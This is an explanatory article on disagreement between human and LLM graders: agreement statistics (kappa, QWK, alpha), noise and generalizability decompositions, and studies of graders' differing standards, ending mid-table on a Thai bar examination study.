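# Disagreement between graders as information: AI assessment that shows several justifications instead of one consensus score

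## How work is scored and how agreement between graders is measured

Unlike a multiple-choice test, an essay, a research paper or a student's clinical report has no answer key, so its mark depends on somebody's judgement of quality. A grader is the person or AI system that makes this judgement; testing organisations also use the words rater, reader and marker. Two competent graders often give the same work different marks, and schools, examination boards and researchers have developed standard ways to combine those marks into one score and to measure how far the graders agreed.

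Most organised grading starts from a rubric, a written list of criteria and score levels that graders must apply. Graders give one overall mark with a holistic rubric, or a separate mark for each trait, such as organisation or word choice, with an analytic rubric. Trait marks give students more information about what to improve but are more demanding for graders, as Gaudeau (2025) notes in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*, a doctoral proposal from that year's Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) student workshop. Some graders also write a rationale, a justification for the score.

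Every rubric is based on a construct, the quality that the assessment's designers want to measure, and rubrics for the same essays can be based on different constructs. ASAP is a collection of American school essays that researchers have used since 2012 to build automated scorers. Graders using the holistic rubric for one of its persuasive tasks are told to ignore errors of spelling, punctuation and grammar, but a later analytic rubric for the same essays includes a trait called "conventions". Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that this mismatch may lower agreement between the two sets of scores, however careful the graders were.

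Specialists judge scores by their reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which a piece of work would get the same score from another grader or on another day. Validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. Scoring essays by word count would be perfectly reliable, but the scores would have low validity as a measure of writing quality.

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, used to score or compare pieces of work. Its instructions usually contain the rubric, sometimes with a few marked examples.

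### From several marks to one

Large testing programmes have long been reluctant to rely on a single reader. *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) describes how the Educational Testing Service (ETS) then scored essays for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Two trained readers marked each essay on a six-point holistic scale. If their marks differed by one point or less, the essay received the average, so a 4 and a 5 became 4.5. If they differed by more, a third reader adjudicated. ETS then averaged the scores for each candidate's two essays and rounded up to the nearest half point.

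Adding a second reader measurably improves how well an essay score predicts later scores. Bridgeman studied 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice, using the score from one sitting to predict the score from the other, which was based on at least four human marks. The prediction was within half a point for 72.9% of candidates with one reader per essay and 76.6% with two. Combining one reader with e-rater, ETS's automated scorer, raised this slightly further, to 77.7%. Averaging therefore brings a score closer to what other readers would give on another occasion. But because this comparison uses the pooled judgement of those other readers as its standard, it cannot show whether a reader who disagreed had a good reason.

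Rules for combining two graders' marks and resolving disagreements vary. ACT, which runs another American admissions test, adds the two readers' marks in each of four writing domains and calls in a third reader when they differ by more than one point. Other projects have the graders discuss their differences. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of advice written by language models, raters who differ by two or more points on any dimension must share their scores and written justifications and agree on a final score, which may be one that neither first gave. In ASAP, the final score is the sum of the two marks for some writing tasks and the lower or the higher of the two for others, according to *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026).

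Whatever the rule, each essay ends up with a single number, which researchers call the resolved score or the gold label. Developers train an automated scorer on thousands of essays with their gold labels, and it learns which features of a text go with which scores. They then test it by comparing its scores with the gold labels of essays it has not seen. *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models* (2021) states the usual goal, which is for a model to agree with the resolved score more closely than the two human raters agree with each other.

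That standard is easier to meet than it sounds. The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (2025), by Manna and colleagues, covers ETS's test of English for foreign students. It reports a correlation of 0.86 between the automated writing scores and the average of two human raters, compared with 0.85 between one human and another. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) An average of two marks is easier to match than either mark alone because it contains less random error. A third human who correlated at 0.85 with each of the first two would correlate at about 0.88 with their average, so the machine's result is close to a human rater's but slightly below it. For speaking, the correlation is 0.89 for the machine and 0.96 for the humans.

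Automated scorers now take part in the scoring procedure they previously imitated. According to *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026), an automated engine has supplied one of the two marks on essays in ACT's international programme since October 2022, and ACT has since extended the arrangement to several programmes in the United States.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of works that two graders gave the same mark. For the three ASAP writing tasks that Huynh and colleagues studied, the human raters matched on 65.3%, 77.1% and 62.2% of essays. Many programmes also report adjacent agreement, which counts marks within one point of each other as a match.

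Both figures flatter graders who use only a few of the available marks, because such graders will often coincide by luck. An ETS paper, *Computer Reader Agreement for the GRE Writing Assessment*, examined this with the essays of roughly the first 1,500 people to take that test, and recommended statistics that correct for chance. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of works on which the graders agreed, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them uses each mark. Suppose that graders A and B each pass or fail the same 100 essays:

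| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 72 | 8 |
| A fails | 8 | 12 |

The graders agree on 72 + 12 = 84 essays, so pₒ is 0.84. Each of them passes 80% of the essays. If their decisions were independent, they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of essays and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, which means the graders achieved half of the possible agreement beyond what is expected by chance.

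A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A negative kappa means the graders agree less often than they would by chance, as might happen if one of them read the scale backwards. Kappa also depends on the mix of marks. If A and B had each passed half of the essays and still agreed on 84, kappa would have been 0.68. The labels that authors often attach to ranges of kappa, such as "substantial" or "almost perfect", are conventions.

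Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, so a 3 against a 4 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 6. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) mends this. *Deep Learning Architecture for Automatic Essay Scoring* (2022) gives the usual weight for a pair of marks i and j on a scale with N levels:

w = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

On a six-point scale, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) gives a one-point gap between two marks a weight of 1/25, a two-point gap 4/25 and the widest possible gap 1. QWK is calculated by adding up the weights for all the observed pairs of marks, dividing by the total expected if the two graders' marks were unrelated, and subtracting the result from 1. Its values are interpreted in the same way as those of plain kappa. QWK is the most common measure in research on essay scoring by language models, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025).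 It can mislead when marks are close together. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found human and model scores highly concentrated around their averages, so it also reported adjacent agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of graders and can be calculated when some marks are missing. Its formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst chooses how much weight to give a gap of each size between marks. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) reports alpha in a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. Three people scored the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. On whether an answer kept to the source documents, alpha was 0.894 and all three gave the same score to 89.7% of answers. They agreed less on correctness, where weighted kappa, averaged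 over the pairs of raters, was 0.60 and one rater marked somewhat more strictly than the other two. The study takes the strong agreement as a sign that the human consensus is "a stable reference" for testing an LLM judge, but the result for keeping to the sources supports that inference much better than the result for correctness.

None of these coefficients shows why graders disagree. A kappa of 0.5 can result from carelessness, one grader's strictness, prejudice, or different ideas of good work.

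### What an average discards

Gaudeau illustrates what is lost when marks are merged, using two essays that three raters each scored from 1 to 5. The averages are identical, so both essays receive the same gold label, but the raters' marks are much further apart on the first essay. With hypothetical marks of 1, 3 and 5 on the first essay and 3, 3 and 3 on the second, an automated scorer would be trained on a label of 3 for both. Those labels omit how much the raters disagreed about the first essay.

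To recover some of what the average loses, Gaudeau proposes a confidence score based on the variance of the marks, which is the average squared distance from their mean:

C = (σ²ₘₐₓ − σ²) / σ²ₘₐₓ

The largest possible variance for three marks between 1 and 5, σ²ₘₐₓ, is about 3.6. It occurs when two raters choose one end of the scale and the third chooses the other. The imagined marks of 3, 3 and 3 have no variance, so C is 1. For 1, 3 and 5, the variance is about 2.7 and C is roughly 0.25. C is a useful but crude warning of disagreement. Marks of 1, 5, 5 and of 1, 1, 5 both give a confidence of 0, although two of the three raters gave the first essay the highest mark and two gave the second the lowest. C also does not record what any rater saw in the text.

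Graders' individual marks are often unavailable. Gaudeau counts five public collections of English essays with trait scores, of which one gives only the averages and another releases only some of the individual marks. Even where individual marks exist, all the trait-scoring systems that the proposal reviews were trained on the merged labels instead.

### Agreement as the goal

Most current work treats the merged label as the target and tries to get closer to it. In a careful 2026 example, Huynh and colleagues studied how changes to a rubric affect agreement between human graders and two LLM judges from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They used three of the ASAP writing tasks and a set of chatbot responses that experts had marked for how well they followed instructions. Because models tend to use a scale differently from people, the researchers compared rankings. Their measure, Kendall's τ,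 is based on how often two graders put a pair of works in the same order, and it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

Some prompt edits raised agreement with human graders. GPT-4o's word-choice scores for the persuasive essays had a τ of 0.439 against the human marks when the model judged all traits at once, and 0.554 when it judged each trait separately and also received background on the task and three marked examples. On the same essays, however, adding background and examples to separate scoring significantly lowered Llama's agreement with humans on three of the five traits. Breaking an overall judgement into parts did not reliably raise agreement either. On the chatbot responses, GPT-4o reached 0.536 with a single overall question, 0.464 with a series of separate yes-or-no questions and 0.167 when it answered all of those questions at once.

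In some cases, AI scores matched human scores much more closely when the human graders agreed with each other. Three experts marked each chatbot response. GPT-4o's τ against their average was 0.792 when all three gave the same overall mark, 0.559 when two matched, and 0.220 when all three differed. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since three different marks on a five-point scale can only average between 2 and 4, which leaves a narrower range of scores to rank. The pattern was weaker for the essays, where it was significant for one of the three tasks and practically absent for the persuasive task.

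Huynh and colleagues conclude from this that high agreement between humans must come first. They write that a rubric cannot repair ambiguous data, but they regard it as the main way to reduce disagreement between raters and so obtain the "stable 'ground truth'" needed to train and test an LLM judge. This is a clear statement of the standard aim. However, the human marks in their experiment came from existing datasets, and the researchers edited the rubrics only for the models. The results therefore show how to move a model towards a human reference score, but not whether a better rubric would have made the humans agree.

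Others reject the aim, at least for some disagreements. They argue that competent graders often differ because they have different beliefs about what good work is, and that a consensus score hides those beliefs from the people who rely on it. They think an AI evaluator should present several justified assessments of the same work, so that teachers and reviewers can see the standard behind each score.

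## Mistakes, strictness, prejudice and differing standards: how to tell them apart

Only some gaps between marks reflect different beliefs about good work. If one teacher gives a persuasive essay a 5 and another gives it a 3, the second teacher may have skipped a page or may mark everything low. We can't tell which from the two scores alone, but repeated marking and written reasons can rule out several explanations.

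### Six sources of a gap

A misreading is a mistake about what the text contains, as when a grader mistakes an opposing view that the student is summarising for the student's own. Mood and occasion affect a grader temporarily, as when the grader is tired or has just read an outstanding essay. Severity is a more lasting tendency to mark everything higher or lower than other graders do.

Graders have to interpret an ambiguous rubric for themselves. If it asks for "support" without saying whether a personal anecdote counts, two careful teachers can apply it differently. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example from language technology, where people label texts to train and test software. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", one person may label Berlin a location and another an organisation, unless the guidelines cover city names that stand for governments.

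A grader is prejudiced when a belief about the writer, such as their race, sex or school, changes the mark. A standard, by contrast, is a grader's stable view of what makes work good and how much each part matters. One teacher may judge a persuasive essay mainly by its evidence, and another by whether it would move a reader.

Researchers who study labelling have drawn up similar lists. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes one by Sandri and colleagues, who divided the causes of disagreement into sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. They found that subjectivity was the main cause when people judged offensive language, though that may not hold for essays. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) adds a source of differing scores that involves no real disagreement. If two graders both find a 3 and a 4 reasonable but each must enter one number,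 they may enter different ones.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The best-known way of dividing up such variation comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy specialist Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted variability in professional judgements, and bias as the average error. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, set out the book's two formulas for readers in radiation oncology:

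mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise is the total variability between people who judge the same cases. Level noise is the part that comes from differences in their average judgements, which among graders means differences in severity. Pattern noise is the variability that remains after those average differences are removed, as when a grader is unusually generous to one essay and unusually harsh to another. Each kind of noise is a standard deviation, so the formula squares them to get variances, which can be added.

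Occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue or time pressure, belongs within pattern noise. If it is independent of the lasting part, the formula extends to:

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

An organisation can measure noise without an answer key. In Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman describes a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same cases to several employees and measures the spread of their answers. The method cannot detect an error that everyone shares. If all the teachers in a school undervalue essays by pupils with foreign names, their marks will agree and the prejudice will add to bias, not noise. Wahid and colleagues make the general point that a psychological bias adds to noise only where it affects people differently.

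Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count stable personal patterns as noise. A teacher who has rewarded evidence over style for twenty years adds to pattern noise, just as a distracted teacher does. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony attributes about three-quarters of a workplace performance rating to noise, including the rater's leniency, mood and idiosyncratic response to the person rated. In *measurement a judgment call*, a review of their book, Kumar also reports that the book treats individual expression as a source of noise.

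The definition of noise covers only "unwanted" differences. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise is a problem mainly for an organisation that wants to decide "with one voice", and that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. Differences between essay graders are therefore noise if the school or examination board wants its graders to be interchangeable. The authors favour reducing noise because it adds to total error just as bias does, but the formulas cannot be used to decide whether a school or board should want interchangeable graders.

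### The same division in generalizability theory

Educational researchers had a similar method decades earlier. Generalizability theory is a set of statistical techniques for splitting the error in a score into its sources, and Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, introduces it with an imaginary test of writing. When every grader marks one piece of work from every student, the variance of the marks has three components:

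σ²(mark) = σ²(p) + σ²(r) + σ²(pr,e)

The letter p stands for the persons who wrote the work, r for the raters and e for unexplained error.

| Component | What varies | Name in *Noise* |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(p) | The average mark of each student's work | Not noise |
| σ²(r) | The average mark each grader gives | Level noise² |
| σ²(pr,e) | Each grader's response to particular works, mixed with error | Pattern noise², including occasion noise |

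Generalizability theory differs from *Noise* mainly in what counts as error. It leaves that choice to the investigator, who must first say which graders and tasks the scores should represent. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a course from the American National Council on Measurement in Education, shows how much this choice matters. In its example, each student writes one essay on each of three prompts, and two raters mark every essay. Some students do better on one prompt than another, which accounts for a variance of 0.05. If the three prompts stand for all the prompts the test might have used, the 0.05 is error and the generalizability coefficient, a measure of reliability, is 0.74. If the investigator cares only about those three prompts, the 0.05 becomes part of what the test measures, and the same marks give a coefficient of 0.88.

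Whether a grader's personal grading pattern counts as error depends on what the investigator wants to know. A university that wants to know how any qualified examiner would rank its students should count each examiner's pattern as error. A student who wants to know what her two supervisors think of her thesis should count their patterns as part of the answer. Neither choice shows that the patterns rest on good reasons.

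### Two graders, two essays

A small example separates pattern from severity. Graders A and B mark the same two essays:

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Grader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Grader B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Essay's average | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Every mark is one point away from the overall average of 4, so the variance of the four marks is 1. The two essays have the same average, and so do the two graders, so all of this variance is pattern difference and none of it comes from essay quality or severity. The consensus score is 4 for both essays, although each grader thinks one is clearly better than the other.

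Now replace B with grader C, who gives the essays 4 and 2:

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Grader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Grader C | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Essay's average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The total variance is now 1.25. The difference between the essays contributes 1 and the difference in severity contributes 0.25, which leaves nothing for pattern. A and C agree that essay 1 is two points better, and C simply marks one point lower throughout. (These are the variances of the marks themselves. Researchers who use marks to estimate how a wider pool of graders would behave divide by slightly different numbers.)

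Severity can still change a student's result. With a pass mark of 3, essay 2 passes with grader A and fails with grader C. Brennan therefore distinguishes absolute error from relative error. Absolute error affects the level of a score and includes severity. Relative error affects only the ranking, and it excludes severity as long as the same graders mark everyone. Adding a point to all of C's marks would remove the gap with A, but no such adjustment would reconcile A and B.

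Analyses of averages can miss differences like the one between A and B. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) tested whether an AI judge's method and the software around it affected its rulings on a set of submissions. The interaction between method and software was 0.0% in an analysis based on average odds, but a table of the individual rulings showed that the two clearly interacted in their effect on which submissions changed verdict.

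### What a second marking adds

In the A and B example, each grader marks each essay only once, so a lasting preference can't be distinguished from a passing whim. As a Council of Europe text on the method explains, with one observation per cell an analyst can estimate only the sum of the interaction (here, the preference) and the error (the whim).

Suppose that A and B mark both essays again a month later, without seeing their earlier marks. Three of the possible outcomes are:

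| Second marks (essay 1, essay 2) | Stable pattern variance | Occasion variance |
|---|---|---|
| A gives 5, 3 and B gives 3, 5 | 1 | 0 |
| A gives 3, 5 and B gives 5, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Both give 4, 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the top row both graders give the same marks again, so the whole difference is stable. In the middle row each grader reverses their preference. Each essay then averages 4 from each grader over the two markings, which means the original gap was occasion noise. In the bottom row the preferences shrink, leaving A with averages of 4.5 and 3.5 over the two markings and B with 3.5 and 4.5. With so few marks, even this remaining difference could be luck, so real studies need many essays.

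Having graders mark again on another day also tests whether they are severe, because a grader who marked every essay low may just have had a bad day.

Fully separating these kinds of disagreement requires all graders to mark the same works more than once, and few studies do this. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* analysed ratings of 299 students in clinical training, each rated by three raters on two occasions. Differences between students explained 23% of the variance, raters 59% and occasions 18%. But each student had their own raters, so the 59% combines the raters' severity with differences in how they judged particular students. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had several AI models score the same texts and found that differences between the texts explained only 34.4% of the variation, averaged over the qualities scored. Its analysis separates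 out the models' average scoring levels, but the remaining variation still mixes random noise with lasting differences in how particular models interpret particular texts.

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, participants judged the same artworks and faces in two sessions, so the researchers could estimate personal taste separately from inconsistency in each person's judgments.

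This design is cheap to run with AI graders. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays at least three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences in the models' severity accounted for a variance of 4,048, or 16.7% of the total. Differences in how the models responded to particular essays accounted for almost as much, at 3,471, and differences between repeated runs accounted for 1,877. Most of the differences in how models responded to particular essays were therefore stable across runs, although the figures do not show what caused them. Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

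LLM judges often score the same answer differently from one run to the next. They are an exception to Sibony's claim, made to McKinsey Quarterly, that algorithms eliminate noise because a machine returns the same judgement each time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on the same questions and attributed 42% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's scores, and 23% in GPT-4.1-mini's, to measurement error. A difference between single scores from two AI graders is therefore no better evidence of differing standards than a difference between single marks from two people.

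### Four tests for a held standard

Each of the rival explanations suggests a test that a held standard should pass.

In the recurrence test, the graders mark the same works again to see whether the difference returns. A difference that returns rules out mood, most misreadings and arbitrary choices between two acceptable marks as its cause.

A grader can differ from colleagues repeatedly on one essay for a reason specific to that essay, such as misunderstanding the same paragraph twice. The test of pattern is therefore whether the difference extends predictably to other works. A grader who values evidence should rank well-evidenced essays higher than colleagues do, including essays that weren't used to identify this preference. Factor studies provide this kind of evidence by looking for groups of graders who weight qualities similarly.

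A uniform shift across all works counts as severity rather than a differing standard. Some strict graders have a considered view that high marks should be rare, but this cannot be inferred from their averages. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* infers personal taste only from the interaction between rater and target, because a rater's average may reflect either a real difference in judgement or a habit of using one end of the scale.

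The test of reasons is whether the grader can explain the difference in terms that others can check against the text. A complaint that an essay cites no sources fails this test if the essay cites four. Patterns in scores alone cannot show a grader's reasons. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that people's ratings of hate speech varied systematically with their age and personality, but acknowledged that these patterns "do not directly tell us" how their beliefs differed.

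Finally, the test of relevance asks whether the reasons concern the construct. The six sources should typically perform as follows:

| Source of the gap | Recurrence | Pattern | Reasons | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Rarely | No | The text contradicts them | Sometimes |
| Mood or occasion | No | No | Sometimes, after the fact | Sometimes |
| Severity | Yes | Same shift on every work | Sometimes | Sometimes |
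| Ambiguous rubric | Often | Often | Yes | Unclear until someone clarifies the rubric |
| Prejudice about the author | Yes | Yes | Often a pretext | No |
| Held standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Disagreement caused by an ambiguous rubric is hard to distinguish from disagreement over standards, because graders often fill gaps in the rubric with their own views. Clarifying the rubric and asking them to mark again helps only partly. If their scores then converge, the graders may have agreed all along about what matters, or they may be following a rule that one of them thinks is wrong.

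Prejudice is the hardest case to identify. Suppose grader B gave essay 1 in the example a 3 because it carries a foreign name. B gives it a 3 again a month later and also marks down other essays with foreign names. The difference recurs and follows a pattern, and the variance components are identical to those of a grader who cares about evidence. B may also offer a respectable reason, such as an unconvincing argument. Hiding the names and asking B to mark again would be more informative than any further analysis of the scores. If B then gives essay 1 a 5, the name probably caused the low mark, whatever reason B gave.

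Hiding names does not help when a grader is prejudiced against something in the text itself. A grader who marks down dialect spellings may dislike the people who use them, or may believe that good writing follows standard conventions. Whether the deduction is relevant depends on the rubric. ASAP has two mismatched rubrics for the same persuasive essays, and the deduction would be irrelevant under the holistic one but could be legitimate under the analytic one.

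### Legitimate subjectivity and bias

Medical educators have closely examined the boundary between legitimate judgement and bias, because they rely on personal judgement to decide when a trainee may treat patients with less supervision. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* (Kleijer, Pool and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes legitimate subjectivity, which is relevant to the ability being assessed, from bias, which is not. An experienced supervisor's sense that a trainee knows when to ask for help is an example of legitimate subjectivity.

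They also distinguish systemic bias, which concerns a group, such as people of one sex, race or religion, from individual bias, which concerns a particular person and may come from hearsay or from giving too much weight to an earlier performance. They cite a study by Tweed and colleagues in which examiners who had scored a trainee on several credible sources changed the score after hearing one extra anecdote. Either kind of bias can be explicit, when the person knows of the attitude and can report it, or implicit, when the person is unaware of it.

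Kleijer and colleagues argue that several interpretations of a trainee's performance can be equally valid, so two observers who disagree need not be departing from one correct view. In Sibony's standard example of noise, two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, so at least one must be wrong. The two positions are compatible if some judgements have a single right answer and others do not. There is usually one correct diagnosis, but it is much less clear that there is one correct judgement of how far to trust a trainee.

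The commentary admits that legitimate subjectivity and bias are not "a clear-cut dichotomy" and calls its model a thought exercise. It has no data showing that anyone can sort real judgements into the two categories. It also describes a case that fits neither category, in which a supervisor believes a trainee is fully capable but withholds permission because the head of department would object. The supervisor's reason is unrelated to the trainee's competence, but it is not prejudice either.

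Experienced supervisors often rely on gut feelings that they cannot fully put into words, and Kleijer and colleagues regard some of these as essential to a good decision. A strict test of reasons would exclude them. But people find it equally hard to report their own implicit bias, so accepting unexplained judgements would let in some prejudice along with the expertise. For an evaluator meant to show people the standard behind a score, the stricter rule makes more sense, because the evaluator cannot show a standard that nobody can state.

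The test of relevance is also limited, because it depends on the official construct being right. A grader may sincerely believe that originality is part of good writing, and give clear reasons, even though the rubric leaves it out. By the rubric, that preference is irrelevant to the score. But the grader disagrees with the rubric's definition of good writing, so the people who wrote it cannot answer the objection by pointing to the rubric.

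## Evidence that human graders hold different standards of quality

Researchers have looked for differing standards among human graders since at least 1950. They have found graders who differ systematically and who give relevant reasons for their marks, but no single study passes all four tests (recurrence, pattern, reasons and relevance), usually because its evidence of recurrence is weak.

### Schools of thought among essay readers

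In the largest early study, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (ETS, 1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers gave them no common rubric, in order to see how opinions differ in "uncontrolled grading".

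The readers used a nine-grade scale, and 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades. No paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, so one reader's grades typically account for only about 10% of the variance in another's (0.31² ≈ 0.10).

If 0.31 is the typical correlation between two readers' grades, the average grades from two panels of 53 readers would correlate at about 0.96. A consensus score can therefore be highly reliable even when most of the readers disagree with each other.

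The researchers used factor analysis to look for shared standards among the readers. This statistical method explains many correlations by a few underlying patterns. Psychologists usually use it to find which test questions people tend to answer alike, but here it shows which readers tend to like the same papers.

The analysis starts from the correlation between every pair of readers, which for 53 readers makes 1,378 correlations. It then looks for a small number of factors, each of which is a pattern of higher and lower grades across the papers. Every reader has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely that reader's grades follow the pattern. If the factors are independent of each other, the correlation between readers A and B should be roughly the sum of the products of their loadings:

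r(A,B) ≈ a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

Suppose that four readers' grades correlate like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

All four readers have a loading of 0.55 on a general factor, which explains a correlation of about 0.3 between any two of them (0.55 × 0.55). A and B agree more than that, so the analysis adds a factor on which only they have loadings of 0.55, and another for C and D. These two factors represent the schools of thought. Together, all the factors explain about 60% of the variance in each reader's grades. The other 40% is random error or a preference that no other reader shares, and the method cannot separate the two.

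In the ETS data, Diederich and colleagues found a substantial core of agreement about the papers' general merit. Five schools of thought explained most of the remaining systematic differences. The factors in a factor analysis come without names, so a researcher has to work out what the readers with high loadings on each factor have in common. *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014), a review essay on Diederich's career, reports that the study drew on the readers' comments as well as their grades, and that its five factors were ideas, mechanics (such as grammar and spelling), organization, wording and flavor (roughly, the personal qualities that come through in the writing).

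Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so the schools of thought do not seem to have simply matched the readers' professions.

A preference that holds across 300 papers is good evidence of a pattern in the grading, and the readers' comments are some evidence of their reasons. Four of the five factors are clearly relevant to good writing. The fifth, flavor, is more doubtful, since a reader who likes the personality behind a paper may be grading the person. The readers did not grade the papers a second time, so there is no direct evidence that their preferences would recur.

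More importantly, over half of the variability in the grades was either random error or the idiosyncratic preference of a single reader. Some of that half may still reflect standards. If only one of the 53 readers cared about humour, this method would not separate that preference from random error. But the shared schools of thought explain only part of the remaining variability, because the common core of agreement also accounts for some of it.

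The researchers found the spread of grades disturbing and described their study as a "stepping stone toward closer agreement." Haswell, a later writer on assessment, quotes Bob Broad's charge that the study "set out to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing. Haswell is more sympathetic, pointing out that Diederich turned the factors into a marking scale with eight criteria, which he meant as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers resolve their differences. On either account, Diederich hoped for less disagreement, but he thought teachers first had to be able to name what they disagreed about.

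An earlier ETS study gives much weaker support. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) applied the same kind of analysis to 20 readers and 38 essays. They found a large general factor and three weak group factors, but warned that the groups could be due to chance. The warning was reasonable because, with only 38 essays, the correlation between two readers whose grades are unrelated will typically differ from zero by about 0.16 by chance, compared with about 0.06 for 300 papers.

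### The same features, weighted differently

Readers may disagree about an essay because they noticed different things in it, or because they noticed the same thing and disagree about how much it should count. Two papers on physics teaching show the second kind of disagreement. *Grading Practices and Considerations of Graduate Students* (Yerushalmi, Marshman and colleagues, 2016) and *From Instructional Goals to Grading Practices* (Marshman, Maries and colleagues, 2016) report on the same 43 graduate teaching assistants, who were taking a training course at the University of Pittsburgh.

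The assistants marked two students' solutions to a problem about whirling a stone on a string. Both solutions reach the correct answer. Student D draws a diagram, names the physical principles and justifies the result, but this reasoning exposes two mistakes that cancel out. Student E writes three lines of working with no explanation and no visible mistake. Those lines also appear in D's solution, so E may have made the same mistakes without writing them down.

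Each assistant marked both solutions out of ten, once as if they came from a quiz and once as if they were homework:

| | Quiz | Homework |
|---|---|---|
| Gave terse solution E the higher mark | 28 (65%) | 25 (58%) |
| Gave fully reasoned solution D the higher mark | 10 (23%) | 15 (35%) |
| Gave both the same mark | 5 (12%) | 3 (7%) |
| Average mark for E | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Average mark for D | 7.1 | 6.7 |

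The assistants also had to explain their marks, and Yerushalmi and colleagues compared the reasons that the two groups gave for E's quiz mark. Of the 28 assistants who preferred E, 16 gave reasons, some more than one. Seven thought the solution contained enough evidence that the student understood the physics, five made allowance for the time pressure of a quiz, and five liked the solution's brevity. Three admitted that the evidence was inadequate. Of the ten who preferred D, six gave reasons, and all six said that E had not shown enough evidence of understanding.

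One assistant wrote that student E "obviously knew what he was doing", while another objected that "we cannot determine if he has fully understood". Marshman and colleagues describe this as a disagreement about the burden of proof. Some graders expect students to demonstrate their understanding, and others assume it unless the solution contains a mistake. The same grader can also give explanation more weight in one setting than in another. One assistant deducted a point from E's solution for having no explanation when it was homework, but gave it full marks as a quiz answer because time was limited.

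These reasons refer to visible features of the work and concern something a physics mark should plausibly measure, so the study is strong on reasons and relevance. It is much weaker on pattern, because two solutions to one problem cannot show whether an assistant would treat other terse answers the same way.

The assistants' general beliefs about grading also differed from how they graded. Almost all of them wrote that grading should help students learn from their mistakes, yet few gave credit for explained reasoning. About half mentioned features such as a diagram or a check of the final answer, but fewer than 20% counted them towards the mark. A grader's reason for a particular mark is therefore better evidence of the standard they apply than a general statement of belief.

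Eighteen of the assistants repeated the exercise after a semester of teaching, and Marshman and colleagues found no significant change in their views of grading. This is mild evidence that individual assistants kept their standards, since a group's overall views can stay the same even if some members swap sides. The researchers want training courses to change the practice of rewarding unexplained answers, which they think teaches students bad habits; they were not arguing for multiple standards.

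### An omission that two examiners forgave

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split among professional examiners. Three qualified examiners, A, B and C, independently marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination, five for each of three essay questions. All of them had the official grading regulation and a model answer, but they did not meet beforehand to align their marking.

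The regulation bases the score on two things, whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. For a correct conclusion, the score bands are:

| Quality of reasoning | Score |
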